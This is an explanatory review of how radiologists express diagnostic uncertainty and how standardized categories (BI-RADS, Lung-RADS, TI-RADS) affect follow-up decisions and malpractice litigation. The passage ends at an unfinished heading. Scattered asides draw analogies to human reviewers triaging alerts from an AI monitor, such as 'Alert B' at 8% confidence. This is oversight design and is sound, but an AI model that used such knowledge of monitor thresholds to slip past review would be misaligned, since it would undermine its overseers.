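Outside systems like BI-RADS, radiologists mostly express uncertainty in their own words, and their wording can affect treatment. In a chest X-ray example from MIT News, a doctor who reads "possible pneumonia" may order another scan, while one who reads "likely pneumonia" may prescribe antibiotics right away.

Radiologists don't use these phrases consistently. When 142 radiologists at one teaching hospital picked their favourite phrase for each of six levels of certainty, the most popular choice for "high likelihood" was "most likely", which only 31% chose.

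How well referring doctors seem to understand radiology reports depends on how researchers measure it. In *Communication in radiology*, da Silva, Mendes and colleagues (2022) had 56 radiologists and 50 referring doctors at a Brazilian cancer centre rank ten terms from most against a diagnosis to most in favour. Agreement was poor, with kappas between 0.10 and 0.35, but the two groups' averages were close. "Suggestive" averaged 7.8 out of 10 among radiologists and 7.6 among referring doctors.

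Averages can hide a lot of disagreement, as they did with BI-RADS. Individual radiologists ranked "indeterminate" anywhere from 1 to 10. The task may have caused some of this spread, because ranking forces people to choose between near-synonyms such as "consistent" and "compatible". At least one radiologist ranked "compatible" as the term most against a diagnosis, perhaps because it is easy to start a ranking from the wrong end.

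An easier task produced a more reassuring result. In *Are We Speaking the Same Language?*, Grant, O'Reilly and colleagues (2021) asked 32 radiologists and 42 emergency doctors to match each of 18 phrases to one of five levels of probability. The two groups differed significantly on only one phrase, "compatible with", which radiologists took to mean a higher probability. But a comparison of groups this small could easily miss a moderate difference, and even if the groups agree on average, the radiologist who writes a particular report and the doctor who reads it may not.

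Whitehead, Forbess and Lee (2013), in *Radiology Reports*, found that 33 radiologists and 67 other doctors and students disagreed on 10 of 36 phrases, including "probable", "suggestive of" and "normal". AuntMinnie's *For the patient's sake, radiology reports must be clear* describes a survey in which patients and radiologists rated 8 of 10 phrases differently.

Doctors can sometimes work out what a hedged phrase means from the rest of the report. In the appendicitis study, two radiologists reread the 152 uncertain reports without looking at the scans and decided that 33 of them meant "no appendicitis", and they were right about 32. The original radiologists had apparently been fairly sure but hedged anyway, with phrases such as "acute appendicitis cannot be excluded". A busy surgeon may read less carefully, and might order another test or operate.

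### Do the words match the outcomes?

Radiologists would mislead doctors if they used "likely" too often, even if everyone understood the word in the same way. Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024) checked this in *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* with 2,662 pairs of reports from one Boston hospital. Each patient had a chest X-ray and then a CT scan, which shows more detail, so the researchers treated the CT report as the right answer. They took the meaning of each phrase from a survey of radiologists by Atul Shinagare and colleagues.

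Radiologists were generally overconfident when they wrote phrases like "likely" and underconfident when they wrote phrases like "possibly". The error also depended on the disease. They tended to be underconfident about a partly collapsed lung and overconfident about infection. Individual radiologists also favoured different words, with one preferring "may" and another "likely".

Wang and colleagues suggest corrections radiologists could make, such as writing "may" instead of "likely" for fluid in the lungs. In their data, these corrections would have improved calibration. They haven't tested whether radiologists would accept this advice or could change their habits. The analysis also depends on a language model that extracted the diagnoses from the reports, and the model was less accurate on the CT reports.

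*CheXthought* (2026), a collection of more than 100,000 chest X-ray readings with the readers' reasoning, suggests that hedging can be nearly useless as a guide to agreement. Readers hedged in about 61% of the readings. Their findings agreed with the original report about 42% of the time when they didn't hedge and about 37% when they did. They hedged in 84% of readings of poor images, compared with 44% for good images, so they may have hedged because of the image rather than doubts about a particular finding.

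### Did a standard vocabulary narrow the gap?

Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, developed a standard scale of words for expressing certainty in 2009. *How sure are you, doctor?* (Panicek and Hricak, 2016) explains that the hospital prints the scale in every report, so a doctor who reads "possible" doesn't have to remember or guess what it means.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
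| Consistent with | More than 90% |
| Suspicious for, or probable | About 75% |
| Possible | About 50% |
| Less likely | About 25% |
| Unlikely | Less than 10% |

The scale did reduce the number of terms in use. Before it, radiologists there used 38 terms for the chance that a prostate tumour had spread beyond the gland. Afterwards, they kept to the five standard terms in 85% of reports. The change took four years, two to prepare and two to settle in. *Degree of Uncertainty in Reporting Imaging Findings for Necrotizing Enterocolitis* describes the increase in use of such scales as modest to moderate elsewhere, where they were optional.

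In the studies of appendicitis and prostate cancer that the same article reviews, patients were also more likely to have the disease when radiologists chose terms expressing more certainty that it was present. But this doesn't show that referring doctors understood the new reports better than the old ones. To test that, researchers would have to give doctors reports with and without the scale and ask them to estimate the probability of disease.

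In *How certain are radiologists*, Lakhani, Sundaram and colleagues asked radiologists to place 26 common terms on a five-level scale much like Sloan Kettering's. The 54 who replied were fairly consistent, and all of them put "very unlikely" at the lowest level. Lakhani and colleagues think earlier surveys found poor agreement partly because ranking a dozen terms is hard. Their survey had no comparison group, so it can't confirm this, but the explanation fits the difference between the Brazilian ranking task and the emergency doctors' answers.

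In the Brazilian survey, 86% of the referring doctors supported a standard vocabulary, compared with 68% of the radiologists, who would have to write in it.

A vocabulary also has to suit the decisions that depend on it. On Sloan Kettering's scale, "unlikely" means anything below 10%, so it would cover breast findings on both sides of the 2% cut-off for a biopsy. It would also cover both Alert B and alerts with a one in a thousand chance of being real.

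## Did standardized categories change follow-up decisions?

Standardized categories changed what radiologists recommended, sometimes substantially. In lung and thyroid imaging, most of the change seems to have come from stricter cut-offs for acting on a finding, which also meant more cancers were missed. There is much less evidence that a standard format improves decisions when the cut-off stays the same.

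### Did recommendations match the categories?

Each BI-RADS category has a standard action, so a radiologist's category and recommendation should nearly always agree. Taplin, Ichikawa and colleagues (2002), in *Concordance of breast imaging reporting and data system assessments and management recommendations*, checked this for 292,795 women who had screening mammograms in 1997. The clinics recorded the category and the recommendation separately.

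| Category | Women | Expected recommendation | Share who got it | Share told to have more images instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative or benign | 269,022 | Routine screening | 99.3% | Not given |
| Probably benign | 11,861 | Check again in a few months | 40.3% | 36.9% |
| Suspicious | 1,625 | Biopsy, examination or surgical consultation | 57.7% | 38.7% |
| Highly suggestive of cancer | 243 | Biopsy, examination or surgical consultation | 91.4% | 6.6% |

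About 97% of the women in the table got the expected recommendation, but that is because nearly all of them had normal results. In the other three groups, only 43% did.

Many of the mismatches probably arose because radiologists chose the wrong category, not because they gave the wrong advice. If a radiologist needs more images before deciding, the right category is 0, "incomplete". A radiologist who wrote "probably benign" and asked for more images may have given good advice, but a doctor who read only the category would have waited six months.

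That explanation works less well for women who already had symptoms, such as a lump, and were having a fuller examination. In *Use of the American College of Radiology BI-RADS*, Geller, Barlow and colleagues (2002) studied 51,673 mammograms of such women from 1996 and 1997. Recommendations matched the category 85% to 90% of the time for categories 1, 2, 4 and 5, but again only 40% of the time for category 3. Recommendations also varied for the 1,648 mammograms that stayed in category 0 without a final assessment. The recommendation was more images for 64% of them and a consultation or biopsy for 20%.

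Over the next few years, radiologists' recommendations matched their assessments much more often. Geller, Ichikawa and colleagues, in *Improving the concordance of mammography assessment and management recommendations*, compared about 2.7 million mammograms from before and after the FDA's 1999 rule on assessments. For screening mammograms with a final assessment of "probably benign", the share with the expected recommendation rose from 51% in 1996 to 76% in 2001. For screening mammograms initially rated "suspicious", requests for more images fell from 41% to 15%.

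The 1996 figure is higher than Taplin's 40% for 1997, probably because Taplin's team used the first assessment and Geller's used the final one, after any extra images. The rise since 1996 is still large, but there was no comparison group, so some of it may be due to training or growing familiarity with BI-RADS rather than the FDA's rule.

A match also doesn't prove that the advice was right, because a radiologist can produce one by changing the category to fit the recommendation.

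### Why was "probably benign" the weak point?

"Benign" and "suspicious" lead to fairly obvious actions, but "probably benign" means the radiologist has to leave a possible cancer alone for six months. *BI-RADS 3*, a review of the category, calls it perhaps the hardest one to use properly. The category's meaning also differs significantly between mammography, ultrasound and MRI, so experience with one kind of scan may not carry over to another.

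Radiologists also use BI-RADS category 3 at very different rates. In a study described in Radiology Business' *'Significant variability' found in radiologists' BI-RADS category 3 usage rates*, those who used it more were no more experienced and detected no more cancers. This suggests that some radiologists may be using it to avoid a decision, although the variation could also reflect differences between their patients.

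The doctors who receive the reports may also have trouble with the "probably benign" category. AuntMinnie's *Unneeded breast surgeon referrals caused by clinician ignorance of BI-RADS terms* describes a survey that asked them what they did with these results. Only 15% responded, too few to establish the claim in the headline.

Category 3 also depends on someone being available to do the next check. *Breast magnetic resonance imaging as a problem solving tool* explains that radiologists in the Dutch screening programme did not use category 3 because the programme invites women every two years and had no way to offer an earlier follow-up. An alert marked "check again tomorrow" would likewise be useless if nobody was assigned to check it.

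### What happened to women with "probably benign" findings?

The largest follow-up studies support the 2% limit on the category's cancer risk. Wendie Berg and colleagues followed 43,628 women assigned to category 3 after a screening mammogram and further imaging. RSNA's *Six-month Follow-up Appropriate for BI-RADS 3 Findings on Mammography* (2020) reports that doctors found cancer in 810 of them (1.86%) within two years. About a third of these cancers were DCIS rather than invasive tumours. Radiologists downgraded 81% of the women to "negative" or "benign", and 11% had a biopsy.

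*Utilization and Cancer Yield of Probably Benign Assessment Category* (Elezaby, Mao and colleagues) used the same national database but included all diagnostic mammograms, not just those that followed a worrying screening result. Of 220,672 women, 2,009 (0.91%) had cancer, so radiologists put about 110 women under surveillance for each one who had it.

An average risk below 2% can include groups with a much higher risk. The odds of cancer were more than four times as high for findings with calcium specks as for those without, and nearly four times as high for women over 70. In Berg's preliminary data, women who had already had breast cancer had a risk as high as 15%, which would put them in category 4B. A company that checks whether its low-confidence alerts are calibrated should check each type of problem separately.

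Radiologists have disagreed about whether the first check could wait a year. In Berg's study, 57.8% of the cancers were found at or before the six-month check, and she argues that this makes the check important. The timing alone is weaker evidence than it looks, because doctors find cancers when they examine patients. If the first check were at 12 months, most of the diagnoses would probably come then.

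Waiting a year instead of six months could let more cancers spread. Among invasive cancers found within six months and tested for spread, 12% had already reached the lymph nodes. Some of these cancers are therefore dangerous, but only a comparison with women who waited a year would show how much the six-month check helps.

The six-month check also misses some cancers. Medical Xpress' *6-month follow-up diagnostic mammograms recommended for women with probably benign lesions* (2008) describes a study of 45,007 first follow-up examinations in which the check had a sensitivity of 83%, meaning it missed about one cancer in six. That is a good reason to keep checking after one reassuring result.

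According to AuntMinnie's *6-month follow-up effective for BI-RADS 3 mammo findings* (2020), only 6% of the women in Berg's study had checks at 6, 12 and 24 months as recommended. Some had good reason to stop, because a radiologist had already downgraded their finding.

Others had disappeared from the data. Berg's team excluded 108,811 women because they had too little follow-up. Two years had not yet passed for 64,417 of them, but the other 44,000 or so had had enough time, and they slightly outnumbered the women in the study. Some may have gone to clinics outside the database.

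These gaps make the 1.86% figure less certain. The study included women only if they had a biopsy or two years of follow-up images. Women with cancer would usually have had a biopsy and been counted, but women with harmless findings who stopped coming would have been left out. The true rate may therefore be lower than 1.86%, unless many of the missing women had cancers that the database never recorded.

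### Fewer false alarms in lung screening

Lung-RADS is an especially clear example of the effect of a new cut-off. *Performance of Lung-RADS in the National Lung Screening Trial* (Pinsky, Gierada and colleagues, 2015) applied its categories to results from a trial that finished before Lung-RADS existed. The trial had screened about 26,000 current and former heavy smokers with three yearly CT scans. The researchers counted categories 3 and 4 as positive and compared this rule with the trial's own.

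| | False-positive rate, trial's rule | False-positive rate, Lung-RADS | Sensitivity, trial's rule | Sensitivity, Lung-RADS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First scan | 26.6% | 12.8% | 93.5% | 84.9% |
| Later scans | 21.8% | 5.3% | 93.8% | 78.6% |

If 10,000 people had a first scan and 100 of them had lung cancer, the trial's rule would flag about 94 of the cancers and 2,633 healthy people, while Lung-RADS would flag about 85 cancers and 1,267 healthy people. The share of flagged people who have cancer (the PPV) would rise from 3.4% to 6.3%, and Lung-RADS would avoid about 160 false alarms for each additional cancer it missed. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a false alarm does and whether the next yearly scan would catch the cancer in time.

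The radiologists' reports were the same in both columns, so a better format can't explain the difference. *Performance of Lung-RADS in different target populations* attributes the fall in false positives to raising the size at which a spot on the first scan counts as positive from 4 millimetres to 6. A screening programme with a plain yes/no report could have made the same change and got much the same result.

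Reducing false alarms doesn't reduce every kind of harm equally. *The pros and cons of lung cancer screening* cites an analysis of the same trial in which Lung-RADS would have prevented about one in four of the invasive procedures that followed false positives. False positives on the first scan fell by about half, so those that Lung-RADS removed were probably less likely than average to lead to an invasive procedure. The review also cites three studies in which 10% to 25% of results were false positives even when radiologists used Lung-RADS.

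### Fewer thyroid biopsies

Thyroid lumps are very common, and most are harmless. Radiologists use ultrasound to decide which ones need a fine-needle biopsy. The ACR's system for these lumps, TI-RADS, assigns each lump a category based on features such as its composition and margins, then uses the category and the lump's size to recommend a biopsy, a later scan or no follow-up.

Hoang, Middleton and colleagues (2018), in *Reduction in Thyroid Nodule Biopsies and Improved Accuracy*, had eight radiologists describe 100 thyroid nodules, 15 of them cancers, and say which ones they would biopsy. The radiologists used their own judgment and didn't know the TI-RADS criteria. The researchers then applied those criteria to the same descriptions, so only the rule for deciding what to biopsy changed.

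The average number of recommended biopsies fell from 80 to 57. Sensitivity fell from 95% to 92%, while the share of harmless lumps that the radiologists would have left alone rose from 20% to 44%. If they had cancelled 23 of their 80 biopsies at random, sensitivity would have dropped to about 68%. Using the TI-RADS rule was clearly much better than skipping biopsies at random, but with only 15 cancers, its true sensitivity is uncertain (95% confidence interval 68% to 98%).

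Most of the cancers that no longer qualified for a biopsy still qualified for another scan. Each of the eight radiologists assessed all 15 cancers, and the rule recommended neither a biopsy nor another scan in only 3 of those 120 assessments.

The rule also made the radiologists' biopsy rates more similar. Using their own judgment, they recommended from 38 to 95 biopsies for the same 100 lumps. With TI-RADS, the range was 37 to 73. This benefit does come from having a shared standard, and it matters to patients because the decision would depend less on which radiologist was working that day.

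Standardized systems can lead to very different numbers of biopsies, depending on their cut-offs. William Middleton and colleagues applied three of them to 3,422 thyroid lumps, as AuntMinnie's *Using ACR's TI-RADS reduces biopsies* describes. The ACR's system would have sent 47.1% of the harmless lumps for biopsy, compared with 79.7% under a Korean system and 78.1% under the American Thyroid Association's guidelines. All three use standard criteria, so standardization itself can't explain the gap. *Comparison of K-TIRADS, EU-TIRADS and ACR-TIRADS Guidelines for Malignancy Risk Determination* found a similar pattern and attributes it to the ACR's larger minimum sizes for biopsying low-risk lumps.

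The ACR's system also finds fewer cancers. In Middleton's study, 14.2% of the lumps it would have sent for biopsy were cancer, compared with about 10% for each of the other two systems. Combined with the rates for harmless lumps, these figures imply that doctors using the ACR's system would have biopsied roughly 10% to 14% fewer cancers than doctors using either of the others.

*Diagnostic Performance of ACR TI-RADS and ATA Guidelines* reports a similar loss, with the ACR's system detecting 89.2% of cancers and the American Thyroid Association's guidelines 98.4%. The ACR's system recommended no biopsy for seven cancers, all in its second-lowest category and at least 3 centimetres across. Four were 4 centimetres or more. The researchers looked at adding a rule to biopsy the largest lumps in that category, which would be a sensible safeguard if it didn't bring back too many needless biopsies.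 A company using AI alerts could similarly send a reviewer any possible leak above a certain size, even at low confidence.

### Did doctors do fewer biopsies in practice?

Most of these thyroid figures describe what doctors would have done if they had followed a rule. Health Imaging's *ACR's thyroid imaging reporting and data system 'dramatically' reduces unnecessary nodule biopsies* describes a study that compared the years before and after one site adopted TI-RADS. The researchers reported 52.6% fewer unnecessary biopsies, but they studied only 114 lumps, and other things may have changed between the two years.

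A randomized trial should be more reliable. In *A randomized controlled trial comparing non-selective versus selective TIRADS-based cytology*, doctors used the European version of the system to choose which lumps to biopsy in 102 patients, and biopsied without that selection in another 93. They averaged 0.9 biopsies per patient with the system and 1.5 without it.

However, much of that difference may not be due to the categories. The group without selection had 150 lumps (1.6 per patient), and the group with it had 108 (1.1 per patient). Per lump, the biopsy rate was 95% without selection and 89% with it, a much smaller gap. The groups may have differed by chance, or doctors may have recorded fewer lumps when they planned to biopsy fewer. Doctors found cancer in seven patients with selection and five without, far too few to show whether the system missed any cancers.

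### Unexpected findings on other scans

Follow-up is especially easy to miss when a scan shows something nobody was looking for, such as a small spot on the lung of a patient who came in after a car accident. The radiologist has to mention the spot, and a doctor busy with the patient's injuries has to arrange another scan months later.

Nobel, van Geel and Robben (2021), in *Structured reporting in radiology*, summarize a 2020 study by Aase and colleagues of a template for this kind of spot. Radiologists described the spot by choosing from six pick lists. Documentation and the follow-up process both improved. The better process is encouraging, but the outcome that matters to patients is whether they had the second scan. Few radiologists used the template. In another study that Nobel and colleagues summarize, trainee radiologists readily adopted checklists only when they were mandatory.

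Standard wording can also prevent unnecessary follow-up. When researchers showed members of the public different versions of a normal chest X-ray report, people understood the template versions better and unnecessary follow-up was less likely. The reports were hypothetical, so participants may have been less anxious than real patients.

### Does the format help when nothing else changes?

Nobel and colleagues reviewed 63 papers on whether templates and menus improve radiology reports. Most of the papers reported improvements, such as more complete reports or more satisfied doctors. But only one study, published as two papers, reached the review's highest level of evidence, and it found no improvement.

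Most of the other studies changed the content of the reports along with the format, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Typically, a group of experts decided what a report on some disease should contain, then built a template that asked for those items. Reports written with the template were more complete, but a memo listing the same items might have worked just as well. In some cases, the experts who chose the items might also have graded the reports.

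An Irish experiment on how well doctors remember reports has a similar flaw. AuntMinnieEurope's *Clinicians glean more from structured radiology reports* says Bryan Buckley and colleagues had 148 doctors and medical students read four invented reports and answer a multiple-choice question about each, without being able to look back. Participants recalled 82.7% of the critical findings from structured reports and 65.1% from unstructured ones. They picked the correct diagnosis 93.8% of the time with structured reports and 81.9% with unstructured ones.

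However, the structured reports described a brain scan and a chest scan, while the unstructured ones described a heart scan and an abdominal scan. The heart report was the hardest, and only 51% of participants identified both of its critical findings. It may have been hard because of its layout, its subject or both. A fairer test would have shown each report in both formats to different people. In practice, a doctor can also reread a report before deciding.

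In *Cohort study of structured reporting compared with conventional dictation*, the study that Nobel and colleagues rated highest, Johnson, Chen and colleagues took more care to change only the report format. They had 34 trainee radiologists report on 25 brain scans of patients with a suspected stroke. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiology residents score lower using structured reports*, the trainees first watched a video of an expert interpreting each scan, so that differences in skill would not affect the results.

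All the trainees dictated their reports the first time. Four months later, they reported on the same scans again, 16 by dictation and 18 with software that built sentences from menus. An expert scored each report out of 100.

| Group | Accuracy, first time | Accuracy, second time | Completeness, first time | Completeness, second time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictation both times | 91.4 | 92.4 | 67.8 | 71.7 |
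| Dictation, then menus | 91.5 | 88.7 | 68.7 | 54.3 |

The trainees who switched to menus wrote less accurate and much less complete reports, while the others improved slightly. The menus contained every feature that counted towards the score, so the trainees left out features that they had heard the expert describe and could have selected. They most often complained that the software took too long and restricted what they could write.

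This was one product from 2009, and the trainees had far more practice with dictation. The expert who scored the reports had also made the videos, and she could probably tell which reports came from the software. Still, the drop in completeness is large enough to justify testing a form with the people who will fill it in. A reviewer who has to record a decision on every alert might get tired of clicking through menus, though an AI monitor wouldn't.

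Omissions can also mislead readers. According to AuntMinnieEurope, half of the doctors in an earlier survey believed that if a report didn't mention an organ, the radiologist hadn't looked at it.

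## Did standardized reporting change litigation?

Nobody appears to have measured whether BI-RADS, or any other form of structured reporting, changed how often patients sue radiologists or how often they win. Measuring this would require comparing claims before and after clinics adopted a system, or between similar clinics with and without one. Any effect on the number of suits is probably small, because most suits accuse the radiologist of missing or misjudging something, and few are mainly about a badly communicated result.

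### Why trends can't fill the gap

AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs* describes an August 2026 study of 399,568 malpractice payments for US physicians in all specialties. Divya Kumari and colleagues used records from a national database covering September 1990 to December 2024, a period that includes the first edition of BI-RADS in 1993 and the FDA's 1999 rule on assessments. The average payment in radiology cases rose from $184,000 before 2010 to $344,197 afterwards.

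BI-RADS may have had nothing to do with the rise. US consumer prices went up by about 40% between 2000 and 2017, roughly the midpoints of the two periods, so if the figures are not adjusted for inflation, rising prices explain about half of the increase. The law may also have contributed, because fewer of the recent radiology cases came from states that had reformed the rules on damages for pain and suffering. A clinic that does more mammograms also has more chances to miss a cancer, so suits against it could rise from year to year even while suits per mammogram fell.

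Average payments are also a poor measure of how well radiologists defend themselves. The database includes only cases that ended in a payment, so the average can rise when radiologists defeat more claims. Suppose 60 patients receive $100,000 each and 40 receive $400,000 each, for an average of $220,000. If better records help radiologists defeat half of the smaller claims, the total paid falls from $22 million to $19 million, but the average payment rises to about $271,000.

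Counting all claims, paid or not, avoids that problem. Yee, in *No need to panic*, cites an earlier study in which the number of radiology claims stayed roughly level over a decade and most ended without a payment. But a level count could mean that standardized reports made no difference, or that they offset something else that would have increased claims.

The 1999 rule applied to every US mammography clinic at once, so researchers can't compare clinics that had to use standard assessments with clinics that didn't. They could still compare lawsuits per mammogram with lawsuits per scan of other types, before and after the rule. The results would be hard to interpret, though, because clinics also moved from film to digital mammography in the following years.

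### What patients sue over

In Kumari's data, 71.3% of radiology cases involved a diagnostic error, compared with 27.6% in other specialties. Other studies separate these errors from communication failures, which a standard report is more likely to prevent.

*The causes of medical malpractice suits against radiologists in the United States* (2013) used the claims histories of 8,401 radiologists who applied to join a network that arranges scans for injured workers. Each year, there were 14.8 claims per 1,000 radiologists over diagnostic errors, with breast cancer the most commonly missed disease. Only 0.7 were over poor communication with the referring doctor and 0.4 over poor communication with the patient, together about 6% of the claims with a stated cause. Another 0.4 were over failure to recommend more tests, which reporting categories that each specify a standard next step might also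 prevent.

A later study of 1,165 US suits against radiologists from 2008 to 2018 found almost the same share. Communication was the main cause in 5.9% of the suits, according to *Diagnostic errors drive 83% of this specialty’s malpractice claims* (Becker's ASC).

The share is much larger if researchers count every factor that contributed to a case instead of only the main one. *The role of radiology in diagnostic error* (Siegal, Stratchko and DeRoo, 2017) reviewed 1,325 cases in which radiology was the service mainly responsible. Clinicians who had read the medical and legal files recorded a communication failure as a contributing factor in 23% of the cases. Many of those cases probably involved other mistakes too, so perfect communication wouldn't have prevented all of them.

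A standard report can't make a radiologist notice a tumour, so it would do little to prevent the largest group of suits. It might help with findings that the radiologist saw but misjudged, if its criteria were good. But in the liver study by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, radiologists missed more cancers with fixed criteria than without them.

A form can also create a new way to fail, because a doctor who relies on a box to flag abnormal results will take an empty one to mean that the result was normal. In one case Siegal and colleagues describe, a radiologist reading a patient's scan for rib pain found a small lump in the lung that needed follow-up. The radiologist didn't tick the "abnormal result" box in the medical record, so the patient's regular doctor never learned about the lump. Three years later the patient had lung cancer with a poor prognosis.

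In another case, a junior doctor read a neck X-ray as showing mild swelling. A second reader correctly recorded that the patient's airway might close, but didn't phone anyone. The patient came back unable to breathe and died before the new result reached the treating doctors.

### How can a category help or hurt in court?

To win a malpractice suit, a patient generally has to show that the doctor owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury. In 1905, a New York appeals court wrote that a physician "is not liable for a mere error in judgment" after a careful examination (quoted in Cannavale, Santoni and colleagues, *Malpractice in Radiology*, 2013). The test is whether the doctor used the skill and care that doctors ordinarily use, and each side usually hires experts to argue about what that means.

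A fixed category can help the radiologist here by connecting a decision to published guidance. Suppose a finding meets the conditions for "probably benign" and the radiologist recommends another look in six months, but the finding turns out to be cancer. The radiologist can point out that BI-RADS recommends a six-month follow-up for such findings and expects up to 2% of them to be cancer.

This could be especially useful against hindsight bias. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who wrote that once jurors have been shown an abnormality on an X-ray and can see it for themselves, it is hard to convince them that a trained radiologist should be excused for missing it. A category chosen before anyone knew the outcome is evidence of how the finding looked at the time, but only if the radiologist noticed the finding. If a radiologist overlooked a tumour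 and reported "negative", the category only records the mistake.

Guidance doesn't give radiologists immunity, either. The American College of Radiology says another set of its criteria, for choosing scans and treatments, is meant only to guide doctors, who make the final decision. Cannavale and colleagues advise radiologists to follow guidelines where they apply and to explain their reasoning where they don't. Reports therefore need a place for radiologists to explain why they departed from a standard recommendation.

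Standard reports are also easier to search for mistakes. The Canadian Association of Radiologists' *CAR Position Statement Structured Reporting* (2023) lists people who handle medical lawsuits among those who can more easily extract and compare information from structured templates. That helps whichever side the information favours. Radiologists' mistakes are already unusually easy to find, because the images last and an expert can reread them years later. Kumari's team suggests that this may be one reason for the higher payments.

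A South Carolina case shows how a patient's lawyers can use the category a radiologist assigned. *Radiologist's failure to diagnose breast cancer results in jury verdict*, by Capozzola, Terrence and Rioth, describes a 39-year-old woman whose 2008 mammogram showed calcium specks in her right breast that had not been there in 2003. Her mother had had breast cancer. The radiologist rated the mammogram category 2, "benign", and recommended another in a year. The patient didn't have one in 2009, and in 2010 doctors found an advanced cancer.

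Her lawyers argued that because the specks were new, the right category was 0, "incomplete". That would have led to magnified images and perhaps a biopsy. The defence replied that the specks were not cancer and her tumour was of a kind that could have grown within six months. The jury awarded $6.9 million, but the two sides had agreed during the trial that she would receive $625,000 if she won.

The radiologist's recommendation matched his category, but this was no defence because the dispute was about whether the category was right. BI-RADS let the lawyers name the category he should have chosen and the steps that should have followed, which made it easier to argue that the error caused the harm. But they could have made much the same argument against a report that called the specks harmless, so the case doesn't show that he would have done better without BI-RADS.

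Relias Media's *Defense Ruling on Appeal for Radiologist Who Reviewed and Reported Imaging Results* describes a New York case with the opposite outcome. A woman had a routine mammogram in 2010. She told an employee about a lump, and her paperwork mentioned breast pain. The radiologist found nothing suspicious and recommended another mammogram in a year. In 2011, doctors diagnosed cancer in that breast, and she later died.

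In June 2021 an appeals court dismissed the case against the radiologist, who had been responsible only for interpreting and reporting the images and had followed accepted practice in doing so. The ruling rested on accepted practice rather than on a BI-RADS category, so it is only indirect support for fixed categories. One judge disagreed, partly because the report had wrongly called the patient "asymptomatic". That error was not about the image but still counted against the radiologist, which is a good reason not to let software fill in a standard phrase by default.

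Fixed categories also make it obvious when nobody took the expected next step. ProAssurance's *Failure to properly communicate radiology exam findings leads to delay* describes a 41-year-old woman with a breast lump whose mammogram was category 0, which requires follow-up. The allegations included failures to recommend a biopsy and make the right referrals, which delayed treatment of an invasive cancer. Category 3 creates a similar duty at follow-up visits. According to *Inappropriate use of BI-RADS category 3*, a radiologist who finds that a lump has become suspicious must raise it to category 4 or 5 and recommend a biopsy. A report that described the change but left the finding in category 3 would be easy to criticize.

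Sometimes the category and the recommendation are both right, but the message doesn't reach its recipient. In a case file from the malpractice insurer NORCAL Group, a radiologist rated a mammogram category 4 and strongly recommended a biopsy. He wrote "biopsy" on the request form and left it in an inbox.

Insurers and legal newsletters choose cases like these for their lessons, so we can't tell from them how often categories help or hurt. Collections of court cases also don't represent claims in general. Health Imaging describes an analysis of 253 US suits over breast cancer from 2005 to 2015, in which 71% ended in a verdict (45% for the doctor and 26% for the patient) and 29% in a settlement. But few US claims against radiologists reach a verdict, and Cannavale and colleagues put the figure at only 3% to 5%.

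### Radiologists overestimate their risk

Radiologists' beliefs about lawsuits can affect patients even if the beliefs are wrong. Radiology Today's *Breast Imaging Lawsuit Risk Overestimated by Doctors* describes two surveys in which Joann Elmore and colleagues questioned US radiologists who worked in breast imaging.

| Survey | Perceived risk of a suit in the next five years | Reported a claim in the previous five years |
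|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 41% | 8% |
| 2006 | 35% | 10% |

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the question about past claims was about mammography, while the one about the future, at least as Radiology Today words it, was about any lawsuit. But the 2013 study of claims histories, which covered all kinds of claims, implies about one claim for every ten radiologists over five years. The radiologists in Elmore's surveys therefore seem to have overestimated their risk by a factor of three or four, even if they were thinking of every kind of suit.

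Many also thought this worry had changed their advice. Elmore's team surveyed 124 radiologists in Washington, Colorado and New Hampshire. RSNA's *Medical Malpractice Concerns Lead to More Breast Biopsies* (2005) reports that 58.5% thought concern about malpractice had moderately or greatly increased how often they recommended biopsies, and 72.4% thought the same about further mammograms or ultrasound scans. About half had faced a malpractice claim, but AHRQ's *Concerns about medical malpractice suits may lead to more diagnostic mammograms* reports that only 15% had faced one over mammography.

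These figures are radiologists' impressions, so they don't measure how many more biopsies women had. But even a small change in the cut-off could matter. Among findings with a 1% chance of cancer, doctors would do 99 unnecessary biopsies for each cancer they found, about twice as many as at the usual 2% cut-off.

Fear of being sued could also tempt radiologists to raise a finding's category to justify a biopsy, although since 2013 BI-RADS has let them recommend a biopsy without doing so. People who review AI alerts may have a similar incentive to escalate too many if their managers blame them for every problem they dismiss.

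### When the AI was right and the radiologist was wrong

Some radiologists now use AI software that flags possible problems on scans, which puts them in much the same position as someone reviewing a monitor's alerts. If they dismiss a flag and the problem turns out to be real, there is a record of the warning.

In a 2025 experiment with 1,334 US adults, Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how jurors might react. Each person read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer, then answered the question "Did the radiologist meet their duty of care to the patient?" (Xi and Shroff, 2025, *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*). Answering "no" counted as siding with the patient. In each case, the radiologist's mistake stayed the same, but participants read different things about the AI. The table shows the results for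 the brain bleed.

| What participants read about the AI | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist didn't use AI | 56.3% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50.0% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% |
| The AI flagged the bleed | 72.9% |
| The AI flagged it, but half of its flags are false | 48.8% |

An accurate flag clearly hurt the radiologist's defense. When the AI missed the bleed, the result differed only slightly from using no AI, and that difference could easily be chance. The pattern was similar but weaker in the lung cancer case, where 78.7% of participants sided with the patient when the AI had flagged the cancer and 65.2% did when it had missed it. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein suggests that people tend to assume AI is always right, and that learning the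 error rates corrects this impression.

Telling jurors that half of the flags were false removed the whole penalty for the brain bleed. That is understandable, since a radiologist who accepted every flag would often be wrong. But half of the flags were real (a PPV of 50%), and the patient was about to receive t-PA, a drug that can make a brain bleed much worse. A 50% chance of a bleed was therefore a serious risk, and someone could reasonably conclude that the radiologist should have taken more care after the flag.

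This matters for monitors when most of the actions they flag are harmless. If a reviewer dismissed alert B and the leak turned out to be real, the recorded 8% confidence might persuade people that the decision was reasonable at the time, but the word "critical" on the same alert might persuade them that it wasn't.

### Reading the scan before seeing the flag

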